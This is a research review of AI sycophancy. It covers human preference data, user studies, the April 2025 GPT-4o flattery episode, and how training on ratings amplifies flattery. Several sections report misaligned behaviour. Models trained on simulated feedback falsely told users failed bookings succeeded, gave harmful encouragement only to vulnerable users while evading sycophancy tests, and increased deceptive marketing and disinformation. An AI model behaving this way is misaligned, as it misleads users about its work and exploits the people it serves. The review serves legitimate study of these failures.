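Sycophancy researchers have relied on votes for years. An influential early analysis, which first appeared in 2023, is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each quality contributed to the workers' choices, using the preference-model formula with a weighted sum of qualities in place of the difference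 in scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1 \phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23} \phi_{23})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of quality $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The analysis estimates the weight $\alpha_i$.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, but the effect was small. No quality shifted the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Workers also favoured truthful answers, all else equal. The figure for matching beliefs combined two of GPT-4's labels, one for stated beliefs and one for implied beliefs, which helped it rank above qualities with a single label.

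Sharma, Tong and colleagues treated truthfulness and agreement as separate qualities, but did not test whether people favored agreement more or less when the user was wrong. If people favor agreement mainly when the user is right, these votes would do little to teach a model to flatter.

### Agreement with right and wrong claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 using HH-RLHF and two other collections of votes. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public type their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers. The researchers analyzed only the 41,783 cases in which the user had made a claim.

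An AI grader first judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or something else. It then scored each answer from 0, for strongly challenging the user, to 6, for explicitly endorsing the user's claim. The researchers compared the score of the chosen answer, $S_{\text{chosen}}$, with that of an answer the voter passed over:

$$\text{gap} = P(S_{\text{chosen}} > S_{\text{other}}) - P(S_{\text{chosen}} < S_{\text{other}})$$

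A gap of zero means the more agreeable answer won as often as it lost. For Community Alignment, the researchers split each choice among four answers into three pairs, matching the winner with each loser. The last column below gives the more agreeable answer's share of wins, excluding ties.

| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | Wins, leaving out ties |
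|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

For HH-RLHF, the two studies found a preference of roughly the same size, 59% in the newer one and 56% in the earlier one, although the newer figure doesn't hold other qualities equal.

The grader's judgments are quite noisy. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other AI models, any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random errors like these tend to shrink a gap, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger. All three graders found a positive gap in every collection.

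These averages hide large differences between kinds of claims. The next table shows the gap for some of them.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
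| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is for warranted agreement. When users state a true fact, voters tend to choose the answer that confirms it. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favor of agreement shrinks from about 15 points for valid claims to 3 points for invalid moral ones, so those workers seem to have rewarded agreement mostly when the claim was valid. A company that saw only the overall gap of 10.6 points might conclude that its raters strongly preferred flattery.

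Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its gap is largest, at 23.4 points, where the user has made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, which is where agreement does the most harm. For the same kind of claim, the gap in Community Alignment is −2.3 points. Both figures are imprecise. The researchers published results for any group with more than 100 pairs, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about 13 points if half its pairs were ties. The Community Alignment gap may well be indistinguishable from zero, but the Chatbot Arena gap would be hard to explain by chance.

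Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement directly, by flagging answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. When only one answer in a pair had this fault, voters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment, calculated from the published percentages. So voters slightly favored flattery in two of the collections and showed no preference in the third.

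Voters reacted more strongly to the opposite fault, in which an answer challenges a valid claim. When only one answer did this, voters chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, about 41% in HH-RLHF and about 39% in Community Alignment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of false corrections. Training on these votes could still make a model too agreeable if the model learns to avoid challenging users at all instead of learning when a challenge is justified.

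In many pairs, both answers were flattering, so the vote can't show whether the voter would have preferred a candid one. The main grader flagged about 42% of the answers it checked in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF for inappropriate agreement, but the two answers differed on this in only about 17% of pairs. These figures suggest that both answers were flattering in roughly a third of pairs, though the true share may be lower because the other graders were less strict.

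### Why the collections differ

The instructions to raters may explain much of the difference. HH-RLHF workers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, so they took the role of a user whose hopes they may not have shared. Chatbot Arena voters wrote their own prompts and could vote for whichever answer they liked. Community Alignment was a study of people's values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this may have encouraged more considered judgments.

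*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that answers from 21 leading models mostly reflected the same values, so people who wanted something else often had nothing to vote for. To build the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers therefore instructed a single model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" for each prompt. These answers differ in outlook but often agree with the user to the same degree, which would explain why 70% of the pairs are ties.

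Ties explain only part of the small gap. If Community Alignment had kept its proportion of ties but its voters had favoured agreement as strongly as Chatbot Arena's, its gap would have been about 5.4 points instead of 1.5. The remaining difference must come from the voters, their instructions, or the prompts and answers they saw. Language is an unlikely cause, because the gap was only 0.7 points in the English part of the collection. The mix of topics doesn't explain it either, since Community Alignment has more material about morals and self-image than the other two collections.

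According to Zhang and colleagues, 44% of the choices in Community Alignment come with a written explanation. Having to explain a choice might make people less inclined to pick an answer merely because it is pleasant, though neither study tested this.

The high figure in Chatbot Arena has another possible explanation. The two answers usually come from different models, so the less agreeable one may also be worse in other ways, such as lecturing the user or refusing to help. The votes don't show whether users disliked these faults or the correction.

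### How large is the bias?

The average bias toward agreement in these votes is modest. Among pairs that differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer wins between 52% and 59% of the time, and some of those wins are deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right on average, but thumbs ratings are collected in a setting that is far from typical.

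People who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product are rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three collections to this setting because its voters also write their own prompts. Its gap grows from 7.8 points when little depends on the user's claim to 16.3 points when much does. In HH-RLHF, where workers only imagine being the user, the gap instead falls from 12.5 to 2.9 points.

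The grader also judged how open each user seemed to disagreement, and the gap varied accordingly. When Chatbot Arena users made a contested claim and seemed unwilling to hear criticism, the gap was 18.8 points. When they made an invalid claim but seemed to welcome criticism, it was −3.5 points, so candid answers did slightly better. People who ask for correction seem to accept it, but the users most at risk from flattery often haven't asked for it.

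The Claude data are consistent with this, because users there also approved of conversations in which they were looking for confirmation. In most of the conversations with reality distortion potential, users actively sought validation and then built on it. Thumbs ratings don't give a figure comparable to the gap in votes, since no user rated two answers to the same question. But the bias that matters for detecting flattery is probably closer to Chatbot Arena's 15 to 25 points on sensitive claims than to the average across all votes.

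## Do users miss flattery, or see it and approve?

Flattering answers could get good ratings because users don't notice the flattery, or because they notice it and like it. The founder who loses $2 on each lunch box and gets only praise may believe the praise, may see that it is overdone but enjoy the encouragement, or may find it grating. Only a founder who finds it grating has a reason to press thumbs-down because of the flattery. One who enjoys it will probably press thumbs-up but could still call the answer flattering if asked, while one who believes it wouldn't know there was any flattery to report.

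All of these reactions occur, and which one a user has seems to depend largely on how blatant the flattery is.

### When users don't notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether beginners notice when a chatbot goes along with their mistakes. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one that predicts income and one that predicts wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then spent 10 to 15 minutes improving it with a chatbot's help. Each student used a flattering chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, without being told that the chatbots differed.

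Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each student message and gave the chatbot a list of any misconceptions. The flattering chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. The corrective one had no such instructions and tended to correct the listed mistakes without being told to. The researchers first tried both chatbots on 80 questions that contained a mistake. An AI grader found the flattering chatbot's answer more validating 90% of the time and the corrective chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time. On open-ended questions, the two did not differ significantly on either measure.

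The students did much worse with the flattering chatbot. On a scale where 0% is the faulty program's performance and 100% is that of a fully repaired one, they gained 49% on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the flattering one. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the flattering chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. The corrective chatbot also weakened their confidence in wrong beliefs about the program, while the flattering one had no significant effect.

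The students then rated both chatbots on seven-point scales, and their ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The ratings may still have differed, because a study of 24 people can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Still, the students did not clearly rate one chatbot as less helpful, even though they had made almost no progress with it and had got about halfway with the other. On narrower questions, they gave the corrective chatbot higher marks for helping them consider alternative ideas, and they thought they had improved the program more when using it. The researchers asked eight such questions, though, and the p-values for these two were 0.02 and 0.04, so chance could explain the differences.

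In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none. Five mentioned something unrelated to flattery, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. The remaining seven described a difference in agreeableness, in how far the chatbot reinforced their ideas, or in whether it offered alternatives. The paper's headline figure, that 71% of users did not notice the sycophancy, counts both the twelve who noticed no difference and the five who noticed an unrelated one. With only 24 participants, the share of such students who would notice the sycophancy could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

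Several students blamed themselves for what the flattering chatbot had done. One thought they had done badly because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had suggested no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open-ended question. Even a student who saw that the chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that "it could have been the way I prompted". People who blame themselves for a poor answer have little reason to press thumbs-down.

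The corrective chatbot did not always get credit for being right. One student told it that the income program wasn't overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data too closely). The program was overfitting, which was one of the planted errors, and the chatbot said so. The student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability, still believing it had been wrong about the overfitting.

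Ordinary users may be even less likely than these students to notice flattery, because they rarely try two chatbots in a row. Bo and colleagues had also exaggerated the contrast between the chatbots and told students to state their own theories first, both of which should have made the flattery easier to spot. But the sessions were short and the work was absorbing, and some students who at first reported no difference could name one after thinking longer. The researchers therefore think they may have underestimated how many people would notice.

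### Agreement that passes for good judgment

Users who miss flattery often still notice that the chatbot agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed a political issue with a chatbot and then said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. Most answered correctly, but accuracy was lower when the chatbot had disagreed, possibly because it did so respectfully.

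However, people tend not to see this agreement as bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political topics. According to a news report on the research, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), one chatbot was instructed to affirm the participant's views on issues such as gun control or abortion, and another to question those views and suggest other perspectives. Participants saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

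The researchers had told the questioning chatbot to push against whatever the participant believed, so it was fair to call it biased. The mistake was to judge the affirming chatbot less biased, when the researchers had just as deliberately made it push in the other direction. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts made a milder version of this mistake when they judged the flattering and critical models equally objective.

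A person can notice that a chatbot agrees with them and still misread why. One of Sun and Wang's participants noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him about driverless cars, but he didn't think anyone had programmed it to. "I think I was making good points," he wrote. In fact, the chatbot had been instructed to support whatever position the user took. If asked, he would have correctly said that the chatbot agreed with him, but he had no complaint about it.

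Sometimes a user can't tell from a single conversation that an answer is flattering. Naveed and Fain described quarrels to their model from each side in turn. The default persona told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the strongly flattering persona did so in 63%. Each party would have seen only the verdict in their own favour, which might have been right for one of them.

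### Flattery that users welcome

Some users know that a chatbot is flattering them and don't mind, or want it to continue. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people discuss sycophancy on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for 73 related terms and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimated that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feeling toward sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9.5% negative feeling.

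These percentages don't show how many users like flattery. The researchers got them by matching posts against a list of emotional words. This method can't detect sarcasm, and it could count a complaint that quotes ChatGPT's "Beautiful" as praise. Also, people who post about a chatbot's manner probably feel more strongly about it than most users do. The reasons these people gave are more informative than the percentages.

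Many of those who valued the validation were dealing with trauma, a mental health crisis or isolation. Some wrote that it had helped them recognise abuse, quieten self-criticism or get through autistic meltdowns, and some credited it with saving their lives. Others wanted to try out ideas without being judged. A user who claimed to work in mental health argued that GPT-4o did more than call people wonderful, because it told them that seeking help had taken courage. Another user compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle of accepting clients without judging them.

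In one exchange, a user found it worrying that a woman in an article had considered ChatGPT helpful during her divorce when it had only flattered her and never challenged her. Another user replied that validation seemed to be exactly what she had needed, and that outsiders didn't know what she was going through.

These are good reasons to press thumbs-up, and some of the answers may not have been sycophantic at all. If a severely depressed person has finally asked for help, it probably did take courage, and the AI is right to say so. Praise may also give people who judge themselves too harshly a more accurate view of themselves. But an answer can comfort a user while supporting a bad decision. Others on the forum worried that ChatGPT was encouraging lonely people to withdraw from friends who were trying to help them. A user who feels understood is likely to press thumbs-up whether the answer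 helps or harms them.

Experiments also suggest that some people choose validation without mistaking it for impartial advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let participants pick one of three chatbots. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely than those who picked the flattering one to say that their choice had given the most objective advice. So objectivity mattered to some participants, but many wanted something else.

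People may not expect to want validation from a chatbot. In a survey of 228 people, also by Ibrahim and colleagues, respondents said emotional support and recognition of their strengths mattered much more from someone close than from an AI. If a company asked users in advance whether they wanted validation, their answers might therefore differ from their ratings.

### When flattery backfires

Blatant flattery can lower trust, at least when people want a fact checked. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants gave their own answer, consulted a chatbot (required for the first question, optional for the other two), and then gave a final answer. Half had standard ChatGPT, and the other half had a version instructed never to contradict the user and to respond with enthusiasm.

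Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering version. Questionnaire scores for trust in language models rose slightly in the standard group and fell slightly in the flattering group.

The setting made this flattery unusually easy to see. Participants who were unsure of the month knew they were guessing, so a chatbot that eagerly confirmed the guess was bound to look suspicious. Many thought its behaviour was abnormal and blamed the custom version or the prompt they had to enter. Carro describes the flattery as "highly exaggerated". She also excluded 70 submissions, some because the participant hadn't followed instructions and others because the flattering chatbot had prioritised accuracy. The results therefore apply to a chatbot that flattered almost every time, which is much easier to detect than a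 commercial model that flatters occasionally.

Carro concludes that participants distrusted the flattery whether or not they could check the answers, but her evidence is mixed. In the flattering group, trust fell significantly only among people who learned the correct answer after each question. Among those who didn't, the change could have been due to chance, but their comments support her conclusion. Sixteen of them followed the flattering chatbot on all three questions, and 15 of these said it was neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve gave its habit of agreeing with them as the reason. They may have followed it anyway because crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly. Their behavior shows that people can keep using a chatbot they don't trust, so continued use doesn't prove that they approve of it.

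In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic only when it came with compliments. The agreeing chatbot began with a balanced overview of driverless cars, then switched to the participant's side once it learned their view. The complimentary version added phrases like "You're absolutely right!" In written comments, 26 participants expressed scepticism about this version, including one who compared it to a "yes man". That is nearly half the group if the four groups were equal in size.

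The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied also recognised flattery in ordinary use, often by its superlatives or by opening words like "Perfect" or "Fantastic", used whatever the question.

 

Other ways of detecting flattery took more effort. Some users submitted business ideas that they knew were bad, and ChatGPT endorsed them. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or reworded it for ChatGPT, which then reversed its answer. Users who run such tests learn something the original answer didn't reveal, but often only after they would normally have rated it.

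Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that heavier flattery kept people closer to their original leanings, even though they liked it slightly less. About 10% of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that it would backfire by making people rethink their decisions.

### Which flattery gets a thumbs-down?

Even users who dislike flattery often respond in ways that don't show up in the ratings. Noshin and colleagues list four responses: users rewrite their prompts or standing instructions to ask for criticism, skim past the compliments, switch to another company's chatbot, or stop using AI for personal matters. They don't list pressing thumbs-down, although some of these users may have done that too. Users who leave also stop rating, so the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who tolerate or enjoy the flattery.

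People who skim past the compliments may be satisfied with the rest of the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn roughly how flattering their chatbot is and allow for it. Consistent with this, talking to a chatbot moved weekly AI users further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. Bo and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users, although these users were no more likely to notice the flattery. Some people may therefore discount flattery out of habit, without being able to describe it or feeling a need to complain.

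Users can also come to dislike flattery only after they have rated it. ChatGPT's encouragement convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation after learning that the model tended to please people. Any ratings the user gave before then would probably have been positive, like those of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

Users are most likely to give a thumbs-down when flattery is obvious, irritates them and gets in the way of something they want, such as a straight answer to a factual question. Stock praise at the start of every reply fits this description, but a one-sided choice of arguments usually doesn't, even though it seems to have more influence on what people think. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.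 Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of arguments on the user's side was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on decisions, and open flattery was the weakest.

A company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find flattery would therefore mostly find the compliments. If it removed those and left the slanted arguments, complaints might fall even though the chatbot misled people as much as before.

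## How does training on ratings make a model more flattering?

Companies that only monitor thumbs ratings will miss some flattery, but training a model on those ratings can also make it more flattering. This happens when the model already gives both flattering and candid answers, and the flattering ones earn higher scores on average. The change affects every user, including the many who never rate anything.

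### From ratings to rewards

To train on users' ratings, a developer first needs a model that predicts them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one for its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million answers, a tenth of which had hearts, and trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer would get one. A company can do the same with thumbs ratings.

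A model that predicts which answers people prefer can learn from ratings of single answers almost as well as from choices between two answers. Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset by training one model on pairs of answers and another on a single answer from each pair, labelled as good or bad. The second model was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred.

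The predicted rating then becomes one of several reward signals, and each round of training makes the answers with the highest combined scores slightly more likely.

Some invented numbers show how the weights matter. Suppose the model writes two answers to the lunch-delivery plan, one that points out the $2 loss and one that only praises the idea. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.8. The thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of $w$, the totals are

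$$\text{candid} = 1.0 + 0.6w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.8 + 0.9w$$

The flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds two thirds, when thumbs make up more than 40% of the total weight. Below that, the candid answer still wins, but by less than it would without the thumbs signal. At $w = 0.5$, for example, its lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05.

The threshold also depends on how well the main signal distinguishes the two answers. If it had scored the flattering answer at 0.95 instead of 0.8, a thumbs weight of one sixth would have been enough to favor that answer. Using the same weight for all prompts could therefore be harmless for arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to score, but still reward flattery in personal advice, where scoring them is harder.

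A small lead for the flattering answer can have a large effect, because training applies it over and over. Suppose $w = 1$, so that the flattering answer leads by 1.7 to 1.6, and suppose the model starts out flattering in 20% of its answers. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. After one round, the model flatters in about 22% of its answers. After ten rounds it flatters in 40%, and after thirty in 83%, even though users' preference for flattery hasn't changed.

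Developers usually limit this drift by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, but the penalty restrains improvements as well as flattery.

### The condition for amplification

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases flattery. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

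Take one prompt that conveys a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ be the average reward for those answers and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ the average reward for answers that correct the user. Finally, let $\beta$ measure how hard training pursues reward instead of staying close to the starting model. For light training, the change in the share of agreeing answers is then approximately

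$$\Delta p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Training on ratings makes a model more flattering if the agreeing answers it already gives score higher, on average, than its corrections, and less flattering if the corrections score higher.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model agrees half the time, so the risk is greatest on questions that the model answers inconsistently. The factor is zero when the model always or never agrees. If the model has learned a fact well enough that it never endorses the user's mistake, training has no agreement to amplify.

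Under heavier training, flattery can grow even when corrections receive higher rewards on average. The exact version of the formula weights each answer by an exponential of its reward, so a few flattering answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

When the rewards come from a preference model, Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers to people's choices. Only choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this difference, and it depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer agreement, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose that in nine such pairs people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and in a tenth pair, where the flattery is grotesque, they choose it 5% of the time. The nine mild preferences contribute about +1.8 in total and the strong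 one −2.9, so corrections get the higher average reward even though people choose agreement more often in nine of the ten pairs. But training also acts on individual answers, so it would suppress the grotesque flattery and leave the nine milder flattering answers with a small advantage over the corrections paired with them.

The researchers checked how often preference models reward agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

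These preference models favoured correction on most questions, which fits the modest average bias in collections of human votes. But when the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery became more common on the questions where agreement scored higher on average and less common on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall rate of flattery could miss the increase.

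The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also doesn't explain why raters would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest it may be because people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, because hired raters often won't share a user's misconception. They haven't tested this, but it matters for thumbs ratings in chat products, which nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

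### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

The best-documented case of this problem in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), indicates that the company was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the update seems to have expanded their role.

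OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the lunch example, a similar weakening of the main signal, from a weight of 1 to 0.5, lowers the thumbs weight at which the flattering answer wins from two thirds to one third. A previously harmless thumbs weight of 0.5 would now reward flattery. This may be why testing each change separately did not reveal the problem.

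Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

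The company launched the update because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these employees are right, the warning before launch was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

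The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the new version. But such a test can add little when a company has already trained its model on similar reactions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted rate of hearts and the change in hearts in A/B tests. The prediction is therefore useful for estimating how users will react, but a developer who trains on it already has a good idea of what the A/B test will show.

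OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and monitored it over the weekend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it was monitoring user feedback among other signals, but does not say whether the share of thumbs-down ratings had risen.

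The previous version, a March update called GG, also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. An A/B test between two flattering versions can at best show which one users like more.

It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its conclusions an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes may have contributed. It had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Retraining the same update without the new thumbs signal would have helped settle the question, but neither account describes such a test.

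OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. These changes address the failure directly, because they allow something other than users' approval to stop a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to let more users test models and give feedback before deployment. This seems less useful on its own, because test users had already approved the flattering version.

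### Experiments that trained on user feedback

Months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-style ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The conversations were about personal problems, political opinions, risky decisions and travel bookings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the models to give more answers like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones.

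The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it learned to please users in harmful ways, such as encouraging bad decisions they wanted to make and agreeing with their political views, however extreme.

The booking conversations show this most clearly. The booking tool always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. This goes beyond flattery, but the cause is the same as in the lunch example, where the founder can't mark down an answer for a loss it leaves out.

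In another experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the tests often found little change.

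The researchers made the 2% easy to recognise by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description. A more serious limitation is that no real people took part. The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to, so the experiments can show what training on such ratings does to a model, but not how often real users give them.

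In a Meta experiment published in 2025, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for predicted hearts. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with real users, with about a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
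|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a preference model trained on expert annotators' choices. It fell as the weight on hearts rose, so what delighted users partly conflicted with what the annotators considered helpful.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave, and the chatbot had learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't asked to leave.

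The researchers didn't measure flattery, so this experiment doesn't show that hearts made the chatbot endorse more mistakes. But their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Training on a signal like that does little to reward accuracy, so other signals have to reward it.

The experiment also shows how few reactions it takes to change a model for everyone. The baseline version received about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers, and the 28% increase added about 28. The training that produced this increase also changed the chatbot's manner in conversations where users weren't going to leave a heart.

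Training on approval can have similar effects when the approval comes from an audience other than the user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

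### Flattery without ratings

Some of a model's flattery comes from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage. The researchers tested whether each version dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and validated users who asked for advice.

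After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest increase in OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The researchers conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

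Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that where sycophancy originates in training depends on the behaviour. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the question included someone's claim about the answer, even models that had only learned to predict text moved toward the claim, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user simply objected. Every version with later training gave in to such objections more often than the model it started from.

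This conflicts with one of Yang and colleagues' results, in which text-prediction models often abandoned correct answers. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues objected to answers without giving reasons, whereas Yang and colleagues also used arguments and citations.

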